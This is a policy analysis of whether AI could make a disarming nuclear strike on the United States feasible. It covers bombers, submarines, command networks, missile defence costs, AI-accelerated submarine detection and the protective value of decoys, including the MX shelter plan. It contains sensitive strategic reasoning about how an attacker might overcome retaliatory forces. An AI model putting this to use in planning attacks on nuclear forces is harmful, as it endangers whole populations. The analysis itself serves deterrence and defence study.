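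It is hard to tell how serious the trend is. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Cory Siskind, whose company Base Operations sells software for analysing such flights. Siskind says the head of US Northern Command put the number at one or two a day across military installations, or roughly 400 to 700 a year, and could not say whether there were more drones or just more sensors to detect them. None of these reports describes an attack on a nuclear bomber, and some of the pilots are probably careless hobbyists. A dangerous flight would therefore be one of hundreds that look alike, so a base commander faces the same problem as someone looking for missile launchers among trucks.

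AI may help analyze these sightings. Siskind describes officers who logged each one in a spreadsheet and turned the data into a slide every day. One command sent its data away for analysis that took two months, and the report was out of date when it came back. Base Operations' software compares flight paths across bases and recommends which paths to examine more closely. The Air Force first funded the work in 2025 and has since extended it through early 2028 for up to $2 million, a small sum by Pentagon standards.

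The wider response has been gradual. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to set up a joint task force to counter small drones. A year later the Air Force was creating a new career field in defending bases against drones and missiles, according to Campbell (2026), *Air Force to create new career field to defend bases from drones*. In September 2026 Hegseth told troops that the Pentagon was "hardening every installation on American soil" against sabotage and drones, according to Turse (2026), *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases*.

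The Air Force has found physical protection the hardest part to agree on. *Netting To Shield F-35s At Tyndall AFB From Drone Attacks* (Trevithick, 2026) describes tentative plans to put nets over fighters at one Florida base, and a continuing argument within the service about whether such protection is worth the money. In October 2026, B-1B bombers, which carry only conventional weapons, left RAF Fairford in England. Two unnamed officials told Turse about a plot against US bombers at a British base. Trevithick (2026), in *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat*, thinks the Air Force might not pay to shelter its most valuable aircraft until there is a disaster.

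### Alert, dispersal and shelters

The best protection for a bomber depends on the weapon that threatens it:

| Protection | Against nuclear missiles | Against small drones launched nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: loaded aircraft with crews close by | Strong, if warning arrives before the aircraft must leave | Weak, because there may be no warning |
| Dispersal: a few aircraft at each of many airfields | Strong, unless the attacker can hit every airfield | Strong, if the attacker doesn't know which airfields to prepare for |
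| Shelters and nets | Weak against a nearby nuclear explosion | Strong against small charges |

During the Cold War, the Air Force kept some bombers ready to take off within about 15 minutes, a practice it ended in 1991. Bringing it back would protect bombers against ICBMs, but they would barely have time to escape missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast. It would also be expensive, tire the crews and put nuclear weapons on aircraft that a drone might reach.

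Dispersal is the only one of the three that works against both threats. Suppose an attacker has to hide a team near every airfield with bombers, and each team has an 80 percent chance of staying undiscovered. The chance that all the teams stay undiscovered is about 50 percent with three airfields and about 3.5 percent with 15, and discovering one team could alert the other airfields. But small airfields usually have fewer guards and sensors, so each team might be harder to discover. Dispersal also takes time, and the Air Force would normally begin it only in a crisis, so an attack like Spider's Web would come before it started.

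Shelters protect bombers even on an ordinary day, when no attack is expected. A shelter that stops a small drone can be much lighter than one built to resist a bomb, but a B-52 needs a very large one because its wingspan is 56 metres. Even thin cover would prevent drones or satellites from seeing which parking places are occupied, so an attacker might waste weapons on empty ones.

### Submarines in port

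Submarines at their piers lack the concrete protection of silos, and one nuclear warhead could destroy several at once without being especially accurate. They also cannot escape as quickly as bombers, because a crew would usually need hours to get a submarine ready and reach deep water. Launch on warning and short-notice alert therefore do little to protect them.

When eight submarines are at sea, they carry about 720 warheads, and roughly 250 more are on submarines in port. Snyder lists submarine ports, along with silos and bomber bases, as standard counterforce targets.

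Conventional weapons can also wreck a naval base. Turse reports that Iranian missiles and drones destroyed US Navy facilities in Bahrain on 28 February 2026. Bahrain is close to Iran, while Bangor and Kings Bay are thousands of kilometres from Russia and China. But Spider's Web succeeded at a similar distance because its weapons were already near their targets when the attack began.

AI makes little difference to whether an attacker can destroy a docked submarine. It could check satellite pictures automatically to see which submarines are in port, but this doesn't reveal where the others are. The most effective protection is to send more submarines to sea. Each one that leaves port during a crisis moves about 90 warheads out of reach. A submarine undergoing major repairs cannot leave, though it may not be carrying any missiles.

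A surprise attack that destroyed every docked submarine, every bomber and all but 25 of the ICBMs would still leave about 745 warheads. Nearly all of them would be on submarines at sea, which the attacker would have to find before it could destroy them.

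## Could AI make a disarming strike on the United States feasible?

To disarm the United States, an attacker would have to accomplish several tasks on the same day:

- **Submarines:** find and track all of those at sea, about eight, and destroy them within minutes of each other.
- **Silos:** destroy 400 missiles before the President can launch them.
- **Bombers:** destroy about 60 nuclear-capable aircraft before they disperse.
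- **Warning and command:** delay the decision to retaliate, or stop the launch order from reaching the weapons.
- **Interception:** shoot down whatever the United States still manages to fire.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a similar list, but adds mobile launchers, which the United States doesn't have, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons with lower yields would weaken the taboo, because an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

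If each of the first four tasks had an independent 90 percent chance of complete success, the chance that all four succeeded would be 66 percent. Interception can make up for failures in the other tasks. A defence that stopped all the surviving missiles four times out of five would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation to 93 percent. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, therefore treats missile defence as the part that makes the whole plan viable.

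### Attacking the command network

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, networks and people that warn of an attack, decide on a response and send launch orders. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, says the American network has more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the network's weaknesses in an interview published by the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026.

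Delaying an American response would be much easier than preventing one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that, as far as the public knows, only the President can order a launch. They note that killing the President might therefore interrupt the process until a successor took over. Pimpale guesses that the interruption would last about 10 minutes, which could be enough for an attack on the silos to succeed. In the earlier example of a Russian attack on Minot, the President had 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmation, and a 10-minute delay would leave four.

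A ten-minute delay in launch orders makes almost no difference to a submarine, whose crew can stay hidden for weeks and fire when an order arrives. Delay helps an attacker against submarines only if the attacker can use the time to find them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an AI forum, describes attacking command systems as a way to gain minutes or hours to search for them.

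An attacker also couldn't be sure what the crews would do if they stopped hearing from Washington. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the Prime Minister, which the crew is instructed to open if it concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The United States has disclosed no equivalent, but Pimpale notes that past presidents gave some military officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

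AI would help most directly with cyberattacks, which are almost entirely software work. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, and thinks such tools could confuse or slow the warning system, though they probably couldn't take it over. Winter-Levy lists three obstacles: the networks are among the best protected in the world, an intruder who stays inside one for long risks discovery, and nobody can test the attack on the real network without appearing to start a war. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves aren't connected to any network.

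The defender has a clear advantage because it can examine its own code openly and fix the flaws it finds. In September 2026 NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for all nuclear-armed countries to carry out safety reviews that take AI into account. But much of the software is old, and a flaw that the attacker finds first may remain unfixed for years.

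### Intercepting the retaliation

If one submarine escapes, the attacker faces about 90 warheads. The table shows how reliable its missile defence would have to be, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 91% |

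To stop all 90 warheads four times out of five, as in the example above, a defence would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.75 percent.

No country is close to having a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 percent, but in an attack with 90 warheads, the United States would use all 44 interceptors on the first 11 and have none left for the other 79. The countries that might attack the United States have more limited defences. Russia has a local defence around Moscow, and China has no publicly known system that covers the whole country.

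Pimpale proposes putting interceptors in orbit, where they could hit a missile while its engines are still burning and before it releases its warheads, so that each hit would remove four or five. But satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to any launch. Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors in orbit for every missile fired from one place, or 100,000 for a salvo of ten. By the same rule, the 20 missiles on a US submarine would require 200,000. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower figure of 1,600 for a single North Korean missile, but says that a modern missile with a shorter burn would require many times more.

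Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion with AI-assisted manufacturing. Half of that is for building the interceptors at $100,000 apiece, and half is for launching 1,000 kilograms each at $100 per kilogram. The same system would cost $250–310 billion at Pimpale's present-day figures of $1,600 per kilogram for launch and $0.9–1.5 million per interceptor, based on a 1980s American design.

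Real programmes suggest the higher figure is more realistic. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, could cost as much as $1.2 trillion over 20 years (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that cheaper rockets alone won't solve the cost problem. Whether an attacker could afford such a defence therefore depends mostly on how far AI can cut the cost of building interceptors.

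### Would AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. He bases this on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar of the other side's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1 and missile defence is uneconomic. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead in AI, while its rival's costs stay the same.

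In Pimpale's own example, however, a tenfold cut only lowers the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. To reverse the ratio, Pimpale assumes a $100,000 interceptor, which is a hundredfold cut.

The evidence does not easily support even a tenfold cut in costs. Pimpale uses the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48 percent of their spending, overhead such as legal and financial work takes 21–22 percent, and producing and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31–51 percent. If AI did all the research, development and office work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold cut, production and launch costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent.

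Pimpale's partial answer is that production costs include hidden research costs. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of units. But a country that built 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs very thinly with or without AI. Most of the remaining cost would be for materials and factory work, and Pimpale's forecast assumes no progress in robotics.

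Some people also expect progress in manufacturing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. This would remove the manufacturing limit, but other countries would probably notice the factories.

### Research at ten times the speed

An attacker wouldn't need cheap mass production if it discovered a much better way to find submarines. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. Before the last of the 12 Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would be 50 years ahead of the level planners had expected it to reach by the time the class retired.

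Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and say that experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. AI has already produced some large jumps. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate that at the rate of progress before 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI program AlphaFold. They also cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional ones. A similar model of the ocean could be very useful for finding submarines.

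The work that AI can't accelerate limits how much faster a project can go. If thinking and calculation take 60 percent of a project's time and experiments take 40 percent, an infinitely fast AI would make the project only two and a half times as fast. For a tenfold gain, experiments and sea trials could take no more than a tenth of the project's original time. AI might reduce the number of trials by simulating them, but the simulations would need data from real submarines.

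Generous and colleagues think AI will be especially powerful where researchers can easily check a solution, because it can then try thousands of ideas. One of their examples is new methods of identifying undersea vehicles. An adversary can easily test such a method on recordings it already has, but confirming that it works on a quiet American submarine in the middle of the Pacific is expensive and difficult.

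A century of progress also wouldn't remove the physical limits on sonar, radar and magnetic sensors. A detection method that nobody has thought of yet is more worrying, and calculations about existing sensors can't rule it out.

### How sure would a leader have to be?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They argue that physics sets hard limits and that a threatened country will respond, often with simple measures such as playing recorded submarine noise through an underwater loudspeaker. Above all, they doubt that a leader would trust the AI's findings. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to stake the country's survival on a system that nobody had tested in war.

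*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for the gain that would justify such a gamble:

Gain needed = [cost of the attack + (1 − chance of success) × damage from retaliation] ÷ chance of success

If we leave out the cost of the attack itself, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success makes sense only if the leader values victory at least as highly as avoiding retaliation. At 90 percent, victory would have to be worth about 11 percent of the damage from retaliation, and at 99 percent about 1 percent. When that damage is the loss of dozens of cities, even 11 percent of it is an enormous loss to accept for most political aims.

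The formula assumes that a country which doesn't attack will be safe. A leader who already expected a nuclear war, or who cared mainly about reducing the damage, would accept worse odds. Winter-Levy explains that most academics see little value in destroying 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal, because the rest would still be devastating. The US government, however, has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An attacker that thought the same way might not need a perfect strike, but destroying nine-tenths of the warheads at sea would still leave about 70.

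### One breakthrough against every submarine

An attacker searching with ordinary sensors needs luck with each submarine separately, but a breakthrough would probably work against all of them or none.

In the following table, the attacker has a new method that, if it works, gives a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, and no chance if it fails. The middle column shows the result if each submarine independently faced the same average danger.

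| Chance that the method works | Chance of destroying all eight, if independent | Chance of destroying all eight, with one shared method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 108 million | 9% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 46% |
| 90% | 40% | 83% |

If the same method threatens every submarine, the chance of losing the whole fleet is close to the chance that the method works. Even if the Navy is right that each submarine has a 90 percent chance of surviving, it could therefore still face a 9 percent chance of losing them all.

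This also changes how much a leader would have to gain for an attack to be worthwhile. If eight submarines each face an independent 90 percent chance of destruction, the attacker has a 43 percent chance of destroying them all, and victory would have to be worth about 1.3 times the damage from retaliation. If the 10 percent chance of failure instead comes entirely from doubt about whether a single method works against all eight, the chance of destroying them all is 90 percent, and the required gain falls to 11 percent of the damage.

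The attacker must still carry out the strike well. If a method has a 50 percent chance of working and, when it works, only a 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the chance of destroying all eight falls from 46 to 22 percent.

Variety is the best protection against a shared failure. While the Ohio and Columbia classes serve together, a detection method that relies on the noise of one class might miss the other, but a method that detects large steel hulls would find both. The rest of the triad adds more variety, because a discovery that exposes submarines would not make missile silos more vulnerable. Generous and colleagues suggest also preparing several very different means of retaliation, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, though they acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

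### Who can build faster?

An attacker can use a discovery only after building the necessary equipment. Pimpale estimates that a country with a strong AI lead would need two to four years to build a network for detecting submarines and three to five years for missile defences. A new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with very advanced AI. The United States could therefore spend several years with submarines that its enemy can detect.

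New submarines are the slowest response, though. The Navy could send more of its existing submarines to sea within days or weeks, and could add decoys or patrol the approaches to its bases more heavily long before a new design was ready. The attacker's schedule is also uncertain. Pimpale says the largest technical doubt is whether AI can help with mass production, because much of the knowledge involved is in the heads of experienced workers and nobody has written it down.

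Large projects also give other countries warning. Nobody could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit in secret, and Winter-Levy expects other countries to start responding during construction. An improvement in software that analyses data a country already collects is more dangerous, because outsiders might not see it. Such an improvement could more plausibly enable an American attack on China or Russia, whose submarines mostly stay in limited waters near home, than an attack on the United States. To search for American submarines, China would first need far more sensors in the open Pacific and Atlantic. Pimpale suggests that a country could hide radar equipment on communications satellites, but says radar is less of a threat to American submarines, which don't depend on shallow coastal waters.

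Very fast AI progress would shorten research but not necessarily the work that follows. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say armed forces would still have to test the equipment, train people and rewrite their plans. They accept that a gap could open if one side advanced faster than the other could adapt.

### Testing without the enemy's help

The attacker could test its ability to detect submarines in peacetime. It could practise finding its own submarines, and a purely passive sensor could follow American ones for months without alerting them. If the tracks regularly ended at Bangor or Kings Bay when a submarine came home, the attacker would have good evidence that the method worked. Such tracking could remove much of the doubt about detection, although, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out, nobody can rehearse a disarming strike.

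Peacetime tests wouldn't show an attacker what happens in a crisis, when more submarines are at sea and the Navy may use decoys or tactics it has kept secret. The attacker also couldn't rehearse destroying eight submarines at once, launching a cyberattack on the real command network, or intercepting American missiles that use all their countermeasures, so these steps would have to work the first time.

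The United States can test its own submarines whenever it likes, knowing exactly where they are and how they sound. It is therefore more likely than any enemy to find a weakness first, if it looks for one. Generous and colleagues warned in November 2025 that the national laboratories and the rest of the defence establishment weren't working on a large enough scale to avoid being surprised.

### When the United States is the target

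Most of these writers consider an American lead in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States' ability to overcome another country's deterrent depends on whether that country has advanced AI of its own. The essay argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use AI to strengthen its forces and keep the attacker uncertain. It predicts that Russia's position will worsen over time because Russia has little AI industry.

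By this reasoning the United States is a very difficult target, since it has some of the world's strongest AI companies. Pimpale put the US lead over China at about seven months, though he thinks China's industrial strength could reverse it. That lead is much shorter than the years needed to build a detection network. But a country doesn't need to be ahead in everything. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, and a Chinese lead in undersea sensing alone might be enough to endanger the submarines.

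China and Russia also each lack something they would need for a disarming strike. China has the AI but only enough warheads to fire one at each silo. Pimpale cites a Pentagon forecast that China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030, enough to fire two at each silo with 100 left over. Russia already has enough warheads but would have to rely on AI models developed elsewhere.

Pimpale thinks the United States would probably wait for a nuclear explosion on its territory before launching its ICBMs, whatever its official options. A 1981 presidential directive said the country would not rely on launching irrevocably on warning, and a White House official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm detonations before launching. Current plans are secret. If Pimpale is right, an attacker could catch most of the missiles in their silos without disrupting the warning system.

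To be safe from retaliation, an attacker would also have to find British and French missile submarines at the same time as the American ones, because NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Pimpale considers it very unclear whether Britain and France would fire nuclear weapons on behalf of a United States that had already lost its own. But in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans to enlarge the French arsenal and give it a greater role in protecting other European countries, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

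## How do decoys change an attacker's odds?

The United States could add decoys much faster than it could build submarines. An attacker would use some of its weapons on the decoys, and it would no longer know how many real targets it had found or destroyed.

### Ten submarines and forty decoys

Suppose ten US submarines are at sea and an attacker has found them all. The attacker can make 20 strikes on contacts, meaning anything its sensors report as a possible submarine. Each strike on a submarine has a 90 percent chance of destroying it. Without decoys, the attacker can strike each submarine twice. Each then has a 1 percent chance of surviving (0.1²), so an average of 0.1 submarines survive.

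If the defender adds 40 decoys that the attacker cannot distinguish from submarines, the attacker has 20 strikes for 50 contacts. Each submarine then has a 40 percent chance of being targeted and a 36 percent chance of being destroyed (0.4 × 0.9). On average, 6.4 of the 10 submarines survive.

Suppose the attacker then gets a classifier, software that sorts contacts into likely submarines and likely decoys. It flags 90 percent of the submarines and 30 percent of the decoys as likely submarines, or 9 submarines and 12 decoys. The attacker can strike 20 of these 21 contacts, so on average it destroys 9 × 20/21 × 0.9, or about 7.7 submarines, and about 2.3 survive.

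| Situation | Average submarines surviving | Warheads on them | Chance of destroying all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 40 indistinguishable decoys | 6.4 | 580 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 40 decoys, attacker has the classifier | 2.3 | 210 | About 6% |

With the classifier, the attacker can expect to destroy most of the submarines that the decoys would have saved, but still has only a 6 percent chance of destroying all ten. That would require the classifier to flag every submarine, the attacker to have enough strikes to cover them, and every strike to work. Under the formula for a gamble on a first strike, victory would have to be worth about 16 times the damage from retaliation, compared with 11 percent of that damage without decoys.

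Decoys also stop the attacker from checking its results by counting. If it knows that ten submarines have left port and it has nine contacts, it knows that one is missing. But if it has 50 contacts and doesn't know how many decoys there are, it can't tell from the total whether it has missed any submarines.

The main limit in such an attack would be the attacker's ability to follow each contact until a weapon arrives, since Russia has enough warheads to aim two at each of 50 contacts. The 20 strikes are therefore better understood as the number of contacts the attacker can follow at once. A decoy that occupies a drone or an aircraft for several days is useful even if nobody fires at it.

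### Quality, number and cost

A classifier helps the attacker only if it flags submarines more often than decoys. If the Navy improved its decoys until the classifier flagged 90 percent of them too, the attacker would have 45 flagged contacts and an average of 6.4 submarines would survive, the same number as without a classifier.

In the next table, the attacker still has 20 strikes, but the number of decoys varies. The attacker uses any spare strikes where they are most likely to destroy another submarine.

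| Decoys | Survivors, indistinguishable decoys | Survivors, attacker has the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| 160 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

The first ten decoys save only about one submarine, because the attacker can still strike every contact once. Beyond ten, each additional indistinguishable decoy helps much more, until returns diminish. It takes more poor decoys to have an effect, because with fewer than about 37, the attacker can strike everything the classifier flags.

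When the classifier flags more contacts than the attacker can strike, a decoy's value is proportional to how often the classifier flags it. It flags these decoys a third as often as submarines, so three of them protect the fleet as well as one perfect decoy. The Navy would need 120 of them to bring the average back to 6.4 surviving submarines.

The same rule determines what a decoy is worth. Suppose a decoy costs $5 million, and following and striking a contact costs the attacker $10 million. If the attacker can't tell decoys from submarines, it must be able to strike each decoy twice, as it would a submarine. That costs $20 million per decoy, a cost-exchange ratio of 4 to 1 in the defender's favour. With the classifier, the attacker has to strike only 30 percent of the decoys, so each decoy adds an average of $6 million to its costs and the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1. Even then, about one submarine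 survives because the classifier didn't flag it. These prices are invented, but they show why a small improvement in discrimination, the ability to tell real targets from decoys, can be worth a great deal to an attacker.

An eleventh real submarine would also help, but it would cost billions of dollars and, without decoys, raise the average number of survivors only from 0.1 to 0.3.

### The MX shelter plan

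The United States once planned to protect its land-based missiles this way. The MX was a large ICBM with ten warheads. By the late 1970s, the Air Force expected Soviet missiles to be accurate enough to destroy it in an ordinary silo. In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, compared this plan with ten alternatives.

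Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters about a mile apart, with the missile in one and decoys in the other 22. A truck about 200 feet long would shuffle the missile and decoys among the shelters. Each shelter would need to withstand an explosion at the shelter next to it, but not a direct hit.

The Office assumed that each Soviet warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. At that rate, an attack with 2,700 warheads would destroy half of the shelters and leave about 100 missiles with a total of 1,000 warheads. The plan would also make the Soviet Union use more warheads than it destroyed. It would need at most two warheads to destroy an MX and its ten warheads in a silo, but 23 to be sure of striking an MX hidden among 23 shelters.

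Interceptors could multiply the effect of the decoys. Under one proposal, each cluster would hide a short-range defence unit that would shoot down only the first warhead aimed at the real missile. Soviet planners wouldn't know which shelter held the missile, so they would have to aim two warheads at every shelter. About 200 defence units would have the same effect as another 4,600 shelters, though the United States would have had to amend or leave the treaty that limited missile defences.

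All of this depended on secrecy. If the Soviet Union learned where the missiles were, it could attack them with as few as 200 warheads.

### Keeping the shelters secret

The Air Force called the problem "preservation of location uncertainty", and the Office of Technology Assessment considered it equivalent to developing a new technology. A missile with its launcher had many detectable signatures. It weighed about 500,000 pounds (227 tonnes), which tilted the ground slightly and made the truck sway differently on corners. Its electrical equipment gave off heat, its propellant released traces of chemicals, its warheads emitted radiation, and its metal parts disturbed the Earth's magnetic field.

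The Air Force planned to design away as many of these signatures as it could, shield or mask others, and imitate the rest with decoys of the same weight. But if the engineers missed one signature that the Soviet Union could detect, it could reveal every missile's location. The United States might never find out, because the Soviet Union would have strong reason to keep the discovery secret. US submarines face the same risk that a single flaw could expose them all.

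The crews could also reveal the missile's location. After maintenance, they had to drive the truck to every shelter in the cluster and either deliver the missile or pretend to. They had to take the same time and use the same equipment at each stop, and a driver who knew where the missile was could reveal it by acting differently.

The public would also have been able to get close, because the fence around each shelter would have enclosed only 2.5 acres (about a hectare) and the roads would have been open to anyone. Many signatures are far stronger at short range. The Office calculated that the magnetic signature would be more than a million times as strong at 100 feet as at two miles. If the truck's disguise failed, a single hidden sensor halfway along a cluster could have shown which half contained the missile.

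Arms control made secrecy even harder, because the Soviet Union had to be able to verify the number of missiles without learning where they were. The shelter design allowed for removable roof plugs, so that satellites could see inside at agreed times.

Even a partial leak would have meant that far fewer missiles survived an attack. Suppose the Soviet Union had a classifier as good as the one in the submarine example, flagging 90 percent of the shelters with missiles and 30 percent of those with decoys. It would flag 1,500 of the 4,600 shelters. With 2,700 warheads, the Soviet Union could strike every flagged shelter once and most of them twice. About 29 missiles would survive, instead of 100.

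The Office also warned that an observer might find the missiles by combining many small observations, none revealing alone. In 1981 analysts would have done much of that work by hand. Machine-learning software is well suited to it, so it would probably be harder to hide the missiles in a similar plan today. The Air Force could, however, use the same software to look for leaks.

### Why the United States dropped the plan

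The number of shelters had to keep up with the number of Soviet warheads. The Office thought the Soviet Union might have 7,000 warheads available for an attack on the MX by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995 if its arsenal kept growing as it had in the 1970s. An attack with 7,000 warheads on the original 4,600 shelters would leave about 17 missiles intact.

| Soviet warheads aimed at the MX | Shelters needed | Missiles needed | Cost to 2000 (1980 dollars) |
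|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | $43 billion |
| 7,000 | 8,250 | 360 | $62 billion |
| 12,000 | 12,500 | 550 | $83 billion |

By these figures, the first expansion would have cost the United States about $4.4 million for every additional Soviet warhead. The Soviet Union could add warheads by putting more, smaller ones on the large missiles it already had. The United States therefore risked spending more to expand the system than the Soviet Union would spend to counter it. The United States would also have had to decide on the larger system by about 1983, before it knew how many warheads the Soviet Union would build. In 1981 the GAO, the congressional auditor, warned that without limits on Soviet warheads the MX might need more shelters, missile defences or both.

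The Office estimated that construction could bring as many as 250,000 people to a thinly populated region of Nevada and Utah and ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland. An earlier review, GAO's *The MX Weapon System*, listed doubts about land, water, electricity and building materials, along with the difficulty of masking so many signatures. Because the shelters were meant to absorb warheads, they would also have drawn attacks to the region. The Office estimated that the additional deaths from fallout in a general attack on US nuclear forces would range from less than 1 million to 5 million. Decoys at sea would not expose people living nearby to this danger.

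The plan was in political trouble by the time Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* describes how his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, set up a panel that March to review the alternatives. Reagan cancelled the shelters in October. His administration argued that the Soviet Union could add warheads as quickly and cheaply as the United States could add shelters. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos and retired the last of them in 2005.

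Nobody found out whether the secrecy would have worked. The Office thought only full-scale tests could settle this, and the Air Force had planned those for 1982 and 1983. The MX episode is therefore better evidence about the cost of land-based decoys than about whether an enemy would have distinguished them from real missiles.

### Road-mobile missiles and Sentinel

A missile on a truck can create similar doubt without thousands of shelters, because the attacker doesn't know where it has gone. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this impractical for the MX, which was 71 feet (22 metres) long. A commission appointed by Congress raised the idea again in 2023, when it reviewed US nuclear forces in light of the growing combined threat from Russia and China.

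According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2024), the commission advised the government to "pursue the feasibility of fielding" some of its future ICBMs in a road-mobile form. Supporters of mobile missiles sometimes overstate this advice. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, wrote, for example, that the commission had recommended fielding them. The foundation also cited a study group organised by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which thought mobility might greatly increase the ICBMs' deterrent value.

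The Heritage Foundation suggested that the trucks could move to one of many launch sites after the United States detected an attack. The protection this gives depends on the warning time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the truck leaves after 10, the truck can drive for 20 minutes. At 50 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about 17 kilometres, an area of about 870 square kilometres. If the attack comes from a nearby submarine and takes 12 minutes, the truck gets less than 2 kilometres away, and one large warhead could probably still destroy it. Trucks that were already dispersed would be much safer, but the Air Force would have to drive nuclear missiles around the country and guard them, and an enemy could look for them with the satellites and software described earlier.

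The missile is Sentinel, which is due to replace the Minuteman III. The Air Force had hoped to put it in the old silos but decided in 2025 that it would need new ones. That September, Balzer, Heinrichs and Peters, one of whom had served on the commission, argued for deploying Sentinel on road-mobile launchers. They wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *Forge Ahead With the Sentinel ICBM, but Consider Making It Mobile* that the need for new silos made it the right time to seriously consider mobile launchers.

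The Air Force is still planning for silos. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the service intends to replace all 450 existing silos one for one, and that a new environmental review began in October. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* gives the early 2030s as the target for the first operational missiles. The defence act for 2026 also requires at least 400 ICBMs on alert, spread across at least 450 silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Unless Congress changes that law, any road-mobile missiles would apparently have to be in addition to those 400.

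The 50 spare silos are a small version of the MX plan. In the earlier example, an attacker fired two warheads, each 75 percent effective, at every missile and left about 25 of the 400. An attacker that doesn't know which silos are full has to spread the same 800 warheads over 450 silos, and about 42 missiles survive. The spare silos already exist, so this protection costs little, but it works only if the attacker hasn't seen which silos the Air Force has loaded.

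China may benefit from the same uncertainty on a larger scale. It has built roughly 320 silos in three new missile fields, and Gebara (2026), an Air Force general, told Congress that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. An attacker who couldn't tell which silos were loaded would need about 640 warheads to aim two at every silo. It isn't clear whether China means to leave silos empty as decoys or hasn't filled them yet.

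### Decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that simple decoys can still attract expensive weapons, even when both sides have drones and satellite pictures. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine was using wooden models of HIMARS, a US-supplied truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukrainian officials said the models had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The officials had reason to exaggerate, but a cruise missile probably costs hundreds of times as much as a wooden model, so the exchange would have favoured Ukraine even if the models had drawn only one or two missiles.

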